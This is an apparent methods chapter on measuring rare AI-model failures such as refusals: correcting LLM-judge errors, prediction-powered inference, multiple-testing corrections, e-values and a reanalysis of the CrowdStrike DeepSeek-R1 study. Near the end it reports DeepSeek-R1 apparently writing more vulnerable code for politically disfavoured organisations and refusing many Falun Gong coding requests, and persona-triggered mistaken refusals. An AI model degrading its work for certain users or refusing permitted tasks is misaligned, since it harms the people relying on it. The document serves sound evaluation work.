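To estimate s and f, evaluators compare the judge's labels with human labels on a calibration set. Using one set for both groups saves labelling but can greatly exaggerate a false association. In the example with unequal false positive rates, the average rate across all prompts is 0.8%. Subtracting this average from both groups gives corrected refusal rates of 1.67% and 0.08%, a risk ratio of 20, compared with 2.7 before correction and a true ratio of 1.

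Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal on real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
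| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate calibration | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse because it divides any mismatch between the models by s − f, known as Youden's J. For Gemma's answers, J was only 0.09, which means the judge barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Even the prediction-powered method (explained in the next section) got only the direction right.

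*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied the reuse of calibration data from an older version of a coding agent. It compared 20 pairs of versions on 250 software issues, using automated tests as the reference. Reusing the older version's error rates increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

Neither study examined rare outcomes. When failures are rare, J may be close to 1, and the main risk of error comes from the numerator, q − f, because it is the difference between two similar numbers.

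#### Unstable and negative rates

Suppose people label 300 answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged three of them. The estimated false positive rate is 1%, but its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.2% to 2.9%. In the diluted example, the judge flagged 1.35% of the responses without the property. The corrected refusal rate could therefore range from −1.7% to 1.2%.

Even if the false positive rate were known exactly, the judge would flag 16 or fewer of those 1,600 responses about 13% of the time. The corrected rate would then be zero or less, and there would be no usable risk ratio.

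Dobi and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

[Var(q) + p² Var(s) + (1 − p)² Var(f)] / (s − f)².

When p is small, uncertainty about sensitivity has little effect on the corrected rate, but uncertainty about the false positive rate carries over to it almost in full. To estimate a false positive rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 9,900 responses, so labelling all 2,000 in the running example would be less work. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. For rare refusals, the correction is therefore often necessary but too imprecise to rely on.

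Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set and excludes values below 0% or above 100%. They also show how to divide the labelling between the two kinds of response. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, by constrained maximum likelihood. These methods describe the uncertainty better or reduce it somewhat, but an evaluator still needs enough labelled answers to estimate the false positive rate precisely. In Crayton's study, correcting each condition separately with 48 labelled responses gave an interval of −14.6 to 19.7 percentage points for one comparison.

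### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge's average error without estimating s and f separately. People label a random sample of the responses, and the evaluator calculates

estimated rate = judge's rate on the remaining responses − (judge's rate − human rate in the sample).

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that this estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, and that in large samples it varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative, and if they are useless, the estimate is the refusal rate in the human-labelled sample. To compare two groups, the evaluator needs a random sample from each.

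The estimate can still be negative. Suppose people label 100 responses from the group with the property, and the judge flags 2.4% of the rest. If the judge missed no refusals in the sample, the estimated refusal rate is 2.4% with no false positives, 1.4% with one, and −0.6% with three. At a false positive rate of 1%, a sample of 100 would contain three or more false positives about 8% of the time.

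Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

effective sample size = L / [1 − ρ²(1 − L/N)],

where L is the number of human labels, N is the total number of responses and ρ is the correlation between the judge and people. Take the judge with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. If half of the responses were refusals, ρ² would be 0.89, and 200 human labels out of 2,000 would be worth about 980. At the running example's refusal rate of 0.6%, ρ² is only 0.34, and the same 200 labels are worth about 290. Phi has a low ceiling when failures are rare, and ρ is the same coefficient applied to the judge and people.

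In Arawjo's simulations, PPI-corrected tests kept the false alarm rate close to 5%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per group, and no statistics with fewer than 15. These numbers are too small for rare refusals, because a random sample of 30 responses from the group without the property would contain no refusals about 89% of the time.

The judge may also add little precision to a paired comparison. Li found that with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's labels narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%.

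Unlike PPI, Rogan–Gladen does not require the calibration set to be a random sample of the responses under study. This is useful when a random sample would contain hardly any refusals, because an evaluator can measure the judge's sensitivity on refusals collected elsewhere. This works only if the judge is equally accurate on the calibration set and the responses under study, and the studies of shared calibration show that this assumption is risky.

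### Checking every flagged response

When failures are rare, the remedy that takes the least work is for people to read every response that the judge flags. In the example with the diluted risk ratio, they would read about 31 responses instead of 2,000. Removing the false positives leaves an average of 5.7 confirmed refusals per group, and the risk ratio returns to 4.0. In the example with unequal false positive rates, the ratio falls from 2.7 to 1. As far as the text allows, the readers should not know which group a response came from.

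*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges used on MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools. Each judge looks for one kind of failure. On a benchmark of 2,482 invented cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 (0.6%) were real failures. The team then changed some of the judge models, told the judges to flag only clear failures, and often required several runs of the same judge to agree. After that, 43 of 88 flags were real, and the judge for mistaken refusals went from flagging 10.76% of cases to 0.20%. The comparison is inexact and may overstate the improvement, because the team checked the two sets of flags by different procedures, the first relying partly on fixed rules, and tuned the judges on the same benchmark. About half of the remaining flags were wrong, so an adjusted judge still needs checking.

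Checking flagged responses cannot recover refusals the judge missed. If the judge's sensitivity were 50% for prompts with the property and 95% for prompts without it, the confirmed refusal rates would be 0.75% and 0.36%, and the risk ratio would fall from 4.0 to 2.1. Reading a random sample of unflagged responses is a weak safeguard. If people read 200 and find no refusals, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5%, or about 30 missed refusals among the roughly 1,970 unflagged responses.

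It is better to test the judge on known refusals from each group, then divide each group's confirmed rate by the judge's sensitivity for that group. This needs far fewer labels than correcting for false positives, because mistaking a sensitivity of 95% for 85% changes the estimated rate by only about 12%. Rohlfs and colleagues ran a similar check with 12 to 79 severe failures per judge, and the final judges caught all of them. With 12 cases, however, the lower confidence limit on sensitivity is only 73.5%, and a judge that catches obvious failures may still miss borderline ones. The evaluator can also add a looser rule, such as flagging every unusually short response, and have people read everything that either the judge or the rule flags.

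In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), an automatic check on a food-ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations, although human review confirmed 23 defects in them. There were no flagged conversations to read, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative whenever nothing is flagged. The judge model's notes often described problems, but the system failed a conversation only for crashes, missing replies and breaches of certain fixed rules, so the notes did not affect the result.

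People miss failures too. In the same study, two annotators independently read 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with eight conversations flagged by both. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one annotator had missed a real defect. Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three human reviewers was more accurate than a single reviewer, and using three is practical when there are only 31 responses to read.

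### Errors in labelling the property

Evaluators often use a model to label the property as well, for example to decide whether a prompt names a drug. Suppose the labels in the running example are wrong for 10% of prompts in each group, regardless of whether the model refused. The evaluator would count 520 prompts as having the property, 160 of them wrongly. On average, each labelled group would still contain six refusals, but the refusal rates would be 1.15% for prompts labelled as having the property and 0.41% for the rest, and the risk ratio would fall from 4.0 to 2.8.

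The dilution is worse for a rare property. If only 20 of the 2,000 prompts had it, the same error rate would produce 216 prompts labelled as having the property, only 18 of them correctly. A fourfold difference in refusal rates would shrink to about 1.25-fold.

*ℓBISG* (2026), a paper on predicting race and ethnicity from names, proves that assigning each person to their most likely group shrinks the estimated disparity towards zero, even when the predicted probabilities are correct. Using the probabilities directly reduced the average error in the estimated racial composition of an electorate from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points. An evaluator could count a prompt with a 70% chance of having the property as 0.7 of a prompt in the group with the property and 0.3 in the group without it. This can still understate the difference in refusal rates if the probabilities don't account for information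 related to refusals.

Dropping unlabelled cases can also bias the comparison. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of language models that infer demographic groups from names, warns that this happens when the reason for the missing label is related to the outcome. Studies of refusals are particularly at risk because the labelling model may refuse to label the same prompts that the tested model refuses to answer. If the labelling model skipped three of the six refused prompts with the property and labelled everything else correctly, the refusal rate in that group would fall to 0.76% and the risk ratio to 2.0. People can label the skipped prompts by hand, preferably without seeing the responses, so that knowing about a refusal does not influence their labels.

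## Testing many properties at once

Once an evaluator has labelled the responses, checking another property takes almost no extra work. They can compare the same twelve refusals against dozens of topics, languages and phrases, but some of these will look associated with refusals by chance. Suppose that each of 100 properties appears in 400 of the 2,000 prompts and that none of them affects refusals. A one-sided Fisher's test at the 5% level gives a false positive for each property 1.9% of the time, so the evaluator should expect about two false positives. If the properties are unrelated to one another, there is an 85% chance of at least one. With hundreds of refusals, each test's false positive rate would be closer to 5%, and the expected number of false positives would approach five.

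Screening also exaggerates real associations. With twelve refusals, a property shared by 400 prompts reaches significance only if six or more of the refusals are among those prompts, an observed risk ratio of at least 4.0. If the true ratio is 2, this happens about 18% of the time, and the estimate is then at least double the true ratio. Picking the largest effect makes the exaggeration worse. Among the 100 harmless properties, the highest observed ratio would be 5.6 or more about a third of the time. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) cites reviews of medical trials whose researchers overlooked multiple testing and so tended to exaggerate the differences between treatments.

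### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose an evaluator tests eight properties and gets the p-values below, where C is the property in the running example. Five of the p-values are below 0.05, the limit used without any correction. Three standard procedures replace 0.05 with stricter limits.

| Property | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
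| A | 0.002 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| B | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| C | 0.019 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| D | 0.024 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| E | 0.040 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| F | 0.21 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| G | 0.48 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| H | 0.83 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Reported | | A | A, B | A, B, C, D |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. With eight tests, each has at most a 0.05/8 chance of reporting a false association. The chance of reporting at least one, called the familywise error rate, is at most the sum of these chances, which is 5%. This limit holds no matter how the properties overlap.

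Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never reports fewer associations. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. In the example it stops at C. Holm (1979) gives a short proof in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*. Suppose m of the properties have no effect. At least 95% of the time, all m of their p-values are above 0.05/m. In that case, if the procedure reaches the first of them, at least m properties remain, so the limit is at most 0.05/m and the procedure stops without reporting any of the m.

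Holm concluded that his procedure should replace Bonferroni's wherever Bonferroni's is used. In his example of ten tests, four have no effect to detect, four have a very large one and two have a moderate one. Bonferroni's correction detects both moderate effects 43.9% of the time, and Holm's procedure detects both 56.5% of the time. Holm's procedure does not make confidence intervals narrower, however.

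Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported associations that are false (counted as zero when the evaluator reports nothing). With m tests, the evaluator finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, then reports that property and every property with a smaller p-value. Property D's p-value is below its limit, so the evaluator also reports C, whose p-value is slightly above its own limit.

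The rule picks the p-value cutoff that reports the most associations while keeping the estimated share of false alarms at or below 5%. If an evaluator reports every property with a p-value up to 0.024, eight tests should produce at most 8 × 0.024 = 0.19 false alarms on average. Four properties meet this cutoff, so the estimated false share is 0.19/4, or 4.8%. Moving the cutoff to 0.040 would add property E but raise the estimate to 6.4%.

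Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks on 15 outcomes. The original report claimed fewer deaths with one of them, based on an uncorrected p-value of 0.0095. Three of the 15 differences are significant after Bonferroni's correction, but the difference in deaths is not. It becomes the fourth significant difference under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

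Its guarantee is weaker in two ways. First, the false discovery rate is an average over whole lists, so the guarantee does not apply to part of a list. If the evaluator added eight properties already known to provoke refusals, with p-values near zero, E would rank 13th of 16 and its limit would rise to 0.0406. The procedure would then report E, although the evidence about E is unchanged. Second, the original proof assumes independent tests. Later work extended it to certain kinds of positive dependence, but prompt properties can also be negatively related. For example, a refusal in Swahili cannot also be in Zulu.

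The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the better choice for making a shortlist of properties to investigate further, because it finds more real associations than Holm's procedure and a few false leads do little harm at that stage. Holm's procedure is better when each finding will stand alone, as in a public claim that a model mistreats speakers of a particular language.

### Leaving out properties that could never be significant

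All three procedures become very strict when failures are few. With twelve refusals and a property that half the prompts have, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.0005, barely within Bonferroni's limit for 100 tests. With 200 tests, no such property could pass.

In 1990, Robert Tarone pointed out that some tests should not count towards the total. If the smallest p-value a property could produce is above the limit, that property cannot cause a false alarm, so the evaluator need not allow for one. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) expresses the rule as a search for the largest limit that satisfies

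limit × (number of properties whose smallest possible p-value is at most the limit) ≤ 0.05.

*Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* gives the smallest possible p-value as C(n, λ)/C(N, λ) for a property found in λ of N prompts, where n of the N prompts fail and λ is no larger than n. With 12 failures among 2,000 prompts, a phrase that occurs in only one prompt cannot have a p-value below 12/2,000, or 0.006.

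Suppose an evaluator screens 100 phrases for an excess of refusals in a set of prompts that produced twelve refusals. Eighty of the phrases occur in one prompt each, and the other 20 occur in 400 each. Bonferroni's limit is 0.05/100, or 0.0005. Under Tarone's rule only the 20 common phrases count, so the limit is 0.05/20, or 0.0025. A common phrase would need nine of the twelve refusals to pass Bonferroni's limit but only eight to pass Tarone's. The evaluator has to decide which phrases count from the number of prompts containing each phrase and the total number of refusals. If the evaluator dropped phrases because their observed p-values were large, the chance of any false positive could exceed 5%.

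*Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (Zhu and Guo, 2017) builds on Tarone's method by calculating each test's actual false alarm rate at any proposed limit. When events are rare, this rate is often well below the limit. The procedure uses the largest limit at which the rates add up to no more than 5%. It reports everything that Tarone's method does and sometimes more. It also prevents an association from being significant at a strict level but not at a looser one, which can happen under Tarone's original rule.

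They illustrate it with nine skin reactions in a drug safety study, with the group sizes enlarged to 600 and 650.

| Reaction | Cases in each group | p-value | Bonferroni | Tarone (modified) | Zhu and Guo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 and 3 | 0.0098 | 0.089 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| Second | 8 and 1 | 0.0170 | 0.153 | 0.068 | 0.047 |

The last three columns give adjusted p-values, which can be compared directly with 0.05. Bonferroni's correction flags neither reaction, Tarone's flags one, and Zhu and Guo's flags both. In Zhu and Guo's simulations, which used event rates of 10% and 20%, the gain became small once each group had more than about 50 people per test. With rates below 1%, the gain should last to much larger samples.

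The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has the same weakness with rare events. In one simulated setting with many Fisher tests, *Controlling false discovery exceedance for heterogeneous tests* (2019) found that Benjamini–Hochberg had practically zero power, while procedures that accounted for which p-values each test could produce still detected a few effects.

When properties overlap heavily, the Westfall-Young shuffling method is usually better still. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* describes it alongside Tarone's correction, for comparisons of networks with seven nodes, where there are around 10¹⁴ patterns to test. To apply it to refusals, an evaluator would randomly reassign the twelve refusals among the prompts many times, each time recording the smallest p-value among all the properties. The limit for significance is the value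 that only 5% of these smallest p-values fall below. If 50 of the properties are near-copies of one another, they tend to raise false alarms together, so the correction for all 50 is little more than it would be for one.

### Properties suggested by the failures

These corrections require the evaluator to know how many properties they tested. Someone who reads the twelve refusals and notices that two contain the same unusual phrase has in effect tested every phrase in the prompts, along with every topic, tone and length they might have noticed. They can't count all of these properties, so they don't know what to divide 0.05 by.

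Suppose 5,000 phrases each occur in ten of the 2,000 prompts. A phrase that appears in two of the refusals has an observed risk ratio of about 40 and a p-value of 0.0014. Even if no phrase had any effect, we would expect about seven to appear in at least two refusals by chance. If someone noticed one of these phrases and then tested it on the same 2,000 prompts, the low p-value would reflect the same coincidence that made them notice it.

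To solve this problem, the evaluator can write down the property, collect new prompts with and without it, and run an ordinary test. The correction for multiple testing then only has to cover the properties tested on the new prompts. Five properties would need a correction for five tests, however many the evaluator had considered earlier. The new prompts also give an estimate of the effect that isn't inflated by selection. Rerunning the original prompts wouldn't work, because it would mostly reproduce the same refusals.

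Splitting the original data into one half for exploring and one for testing is also valid, but with twelve refusals, each half has only about six. It is usually better to explore with all twelve and then write several hundred new prompts to test the suspected property.

### Letting a model search for patterns

Language models can now generate and test such hypotheses by themselves, far faster than a person could. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, measured how often the patterns such models report are real. An investigator model proposed claims about when another model behaves in a certain way. The five tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and situations in which an image generator draws too many right-handed people.

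Nobody knows the true list of patterns in such a model, so the researchers retested every reported pattern with 100 fresh queries and used the p-values to estimate the share that were false. A false pattern gives a p-value above 0.5 about half of the time, so doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 gives a rough count of the false patterns.

Five search strategies relied on the investigator's own judgement instead of a statistical test. Their average false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95, and the rates varied widely between tasks. On the recipe task, one strategy had a rate of 0.08 when a Claude model ran the search and 0.83 when a Gemini model did.

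#### E-values and the eBH rule

Madras and colleagues replaced p-values with e-values to control the false discovery rate. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no association. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet that there is an association. If there is none, the bet does not make money on average, so the chance of a payout of 20 dollars or more is at most 5%. A large e-value is therefore evidence of an association.

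The researchers convert a p-value into an e-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5/√p. The running example's p-value of 0.019 becomes an e-value of only 3.6, and it takes a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20. The advantage over ordinary p-values is that an evaluator can multiply e-values from successive batches of fresh prompts and stop at any time, as a gambler can stake the winnings again.

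The eBH rule is the counterpart of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With K hypotheses and a target rate α, it finds the largest k for which

k × (k-th largest e-value)/K ≥ 1/α,

and reports the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. Unlike the guarantee for p-values, this one holds for any kind of dependence between the tests. The price is power. Converted with κ = 0.5, the eight p-values in the earlier table give e-values of at most 11.2, and the rule reports none of them. If two further batches each gave property A a p-value of 0.002 again, its e-value would be 11.2³, or about 1,400, and it would pass easily.

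Madras and colleagues spent half of each search's queries on finding patterns and the other half on testing them, then applied a more powerful "boosted" version of eBH with a target false discovery rate of 10%. This lowered the rate to around the target, but produced 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same total number of queries. On some tasks, the rate remained above the target. For the handedness task, patterns that the tested model itself suggested still had an estimated false discovery rate of 29%, possibly because some were too vague to test consistently.

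#### DISCO

Part of the lost power comes from having to fix K in advance. An evaluator who allows for 50 hypotheses but tests only 20 needs e-values 2.5 times as large as necessary. The researchers' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. That number could depend on the results, which would invalidate the usual proof, so DISCO restricts the search. It stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches 50 or after three batches. In the standard form, the component that picks the next hypothesis is given each e-value only as a broad range. On the text tasks, DISCO averaged 7.1 confirmed patterns per search, compared with 4.4 for a similar method with K fixed in advance. Both had estimated false discovery rates of about 1% or less.

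None of the five tasks involved rare failures, and DISCO would need different settings to handle them. The researchers' program abandons a hypothesis when its e-value drops below 0.99. A batch with no failures gives an ordinary one-sided p-value of 1 and an e-value equal to κ, which is typically well below 0.99. With batches of 30 prompts, the size used in the paper's synthetic experiments, the first batch for a property with a 1.5% refusal rate would contain no refusals 64% of the time. DISCO would therefore usually discard a real fourfold association at the first step. Batches of several hundred prompts would avoid this.

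### The DeepSeek code study

A widely reported finding about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 shows how much can depend on the number of comparisons. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike had the model complete 50 coding tasks, five times each, under 121 versions of its standing instructions. These specified whom the model was writing for, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organization run by Uyghurs. Another language model scored the security of the code in the 30,250 responses.

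Without such details, 19% of responses contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The risk ratio is 1.43, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50%. It also reports that several versions differed significantly from the baseline, but gives no counts, test or correction for multiple comparisons.

The following table is a reconstruction from the published percentages. It assumes that the baseline, like the Tibet version, consists of 250 responses.

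| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibet, industrial control system | 68 | 182 | 250 |
| Baseline | 48 | 202 | 250 |

Assuming the responses are independent, Pearson's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.034. (It is 0.026 if the baseline had 47 vulnerable responses, which also rounds to 19%.) Either value would be modest evidence if this were a single comparison planned in advance. With 120 comparisons to the baseline, however, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0004, and about six p-values would fall below 0.05 even if the details made no difference.

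The Tibet version seems to have had one of the largest increases, since CrowdStrike's headline figure is "up to 50%". If every version had a true rate of exactly 19%, the highest of 120 observed rates would be about 25% on average, and at least one would reach 27.2% about 11% of the time. This one result could therefore plausibly be luck, and even if the effect is real, the true rate is probably below 27.2%.

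Assuming the responses are independent could make the evidence look too weak or too strong. Every version used the same 50 tasks, so matching responses by task would remove the variation in difficulty and could produce a much smaller p-value. But if mentioning Tibet matters only for a few tasks, 50 tasks are a small sample for a claim about code in general.

An analyst could settle the statistical question with the number of vulnerable responses out of five for each task under each of the 121 versions. They could repeatedly shuffle the versions within each task and record the largest increase over the baseline each time. This would account for the matching, the shared baseline and the number of comparisons together. A more powerful approach would be to group the versions by political detail, for example pooling all those that mention Tibet, whatever the organization. That would leave eight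 comparisons, each based on far more responses.

Two of the reported effects may be large enough to remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State. If that means the share of vulnerable responses doubled to 38%, the p-value with 250 responses in each group would be about 0.000003. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Chance is very unlikely to explain that rate if the model seldom refuses the same tasks otherwise. A refused task produces no code to score, so the vulnerability rate for Falun Gong depends on whether CrowdStrike left refusals out or counted them as secure.

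*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, tried to replicate the study and found no noticeable difference. It tested two of the political details and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. With 100 responses per group, a study would detect an increase from 19% to 27.2% only about 28% of the time. The baseline was also much higher, with 85% of responses judged vulnerable in one experiment, which left little room for an increase. A further test on 282 samples, scored by fixed rules instead of a language model, also found no difference. These results are weak evidence against the original claim, and gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike left out details that might matter.

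### One regression instead of many tests

Estimating all the effects together is another way to limit the number of comparisons. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied whether asking a model to judge a text as a particular kind of person would, such as a Muslim or a disabled person, leads to mistaken refusals. The study used 15 personas, 16 open models, three classification tasks and nine prompt wordings. Testing 14 personas against a reference persona separately for every model and task would take 672 tests. The researchers instead assigned personas and wordings to texts at random and fitted one logistic regression with 39 coefficients, 14 of them for personas.

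Compared with an atheist persona, the coefficient was 2.62 for a Black persona (an odds ratio of 13.7), 2.18 for a white persona (an odds ratio of 8.8), and −0.06 for a man, or almost no difference. The choice of model and task mattered more than the persona. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.37% for judging whether one sentence follows from another to 14.68% for rating offensiveness. The researchers concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the effects of personas.

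The regression's odds ratio of 13.7 is easy to misread because the average refusal rates, 14.67% for the Black persona and 4.49% for the atheist, give an odds ratio of only 3.7. The regression compares personas within the same model, task and wording, which, as with mixed models, can produce a much larger odds ratio than comparing averages does.

The regression also assumes that each persona has the same odds ratio in every model. This is probably wrong, because Llama models from the older generations refused the Black persona most often, while Qwen1.5-32B refused the non-binary persona most often. Allowing the effects to differ by model would require 224 persona coefficients instead of 14, which brings back much of the multiple testing problem. Even the original 14 need a correction. With roughly 160,000 refusals, most of the persona effects would easily pass Holm's limits if the responses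 were independent, but they were not, since each text appeared in ten versions and went to all 16 models.

Qwen2.5-32B never refused, and its coefficient of −19.34 was one of only two model coefficients that were not statistically significant. Separation produces this pattern, and data from a model that never refuses can't show which personas provoke refusals. The labelling rule may also have miscounted refusals, because it included any reply beginning with "No," as one. Some prompts asked whether a given person would classify a text in a certain way, and "No" could be a direct answer.

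Joint regression is most useful when two properties overlap, as drug names and questions about doses do, because separate tests may flag both. It needs enough prompts with only one of the two properties, and enough failures. A common rule of thumb is at least ten failures per coefficient, so the twelve refusals in the running example would support a regression with one property. For a screen of 100 properties, the evaluator would do better to test each separately, set the limit by shuffling, and save the regression for a larger set of new prompts.
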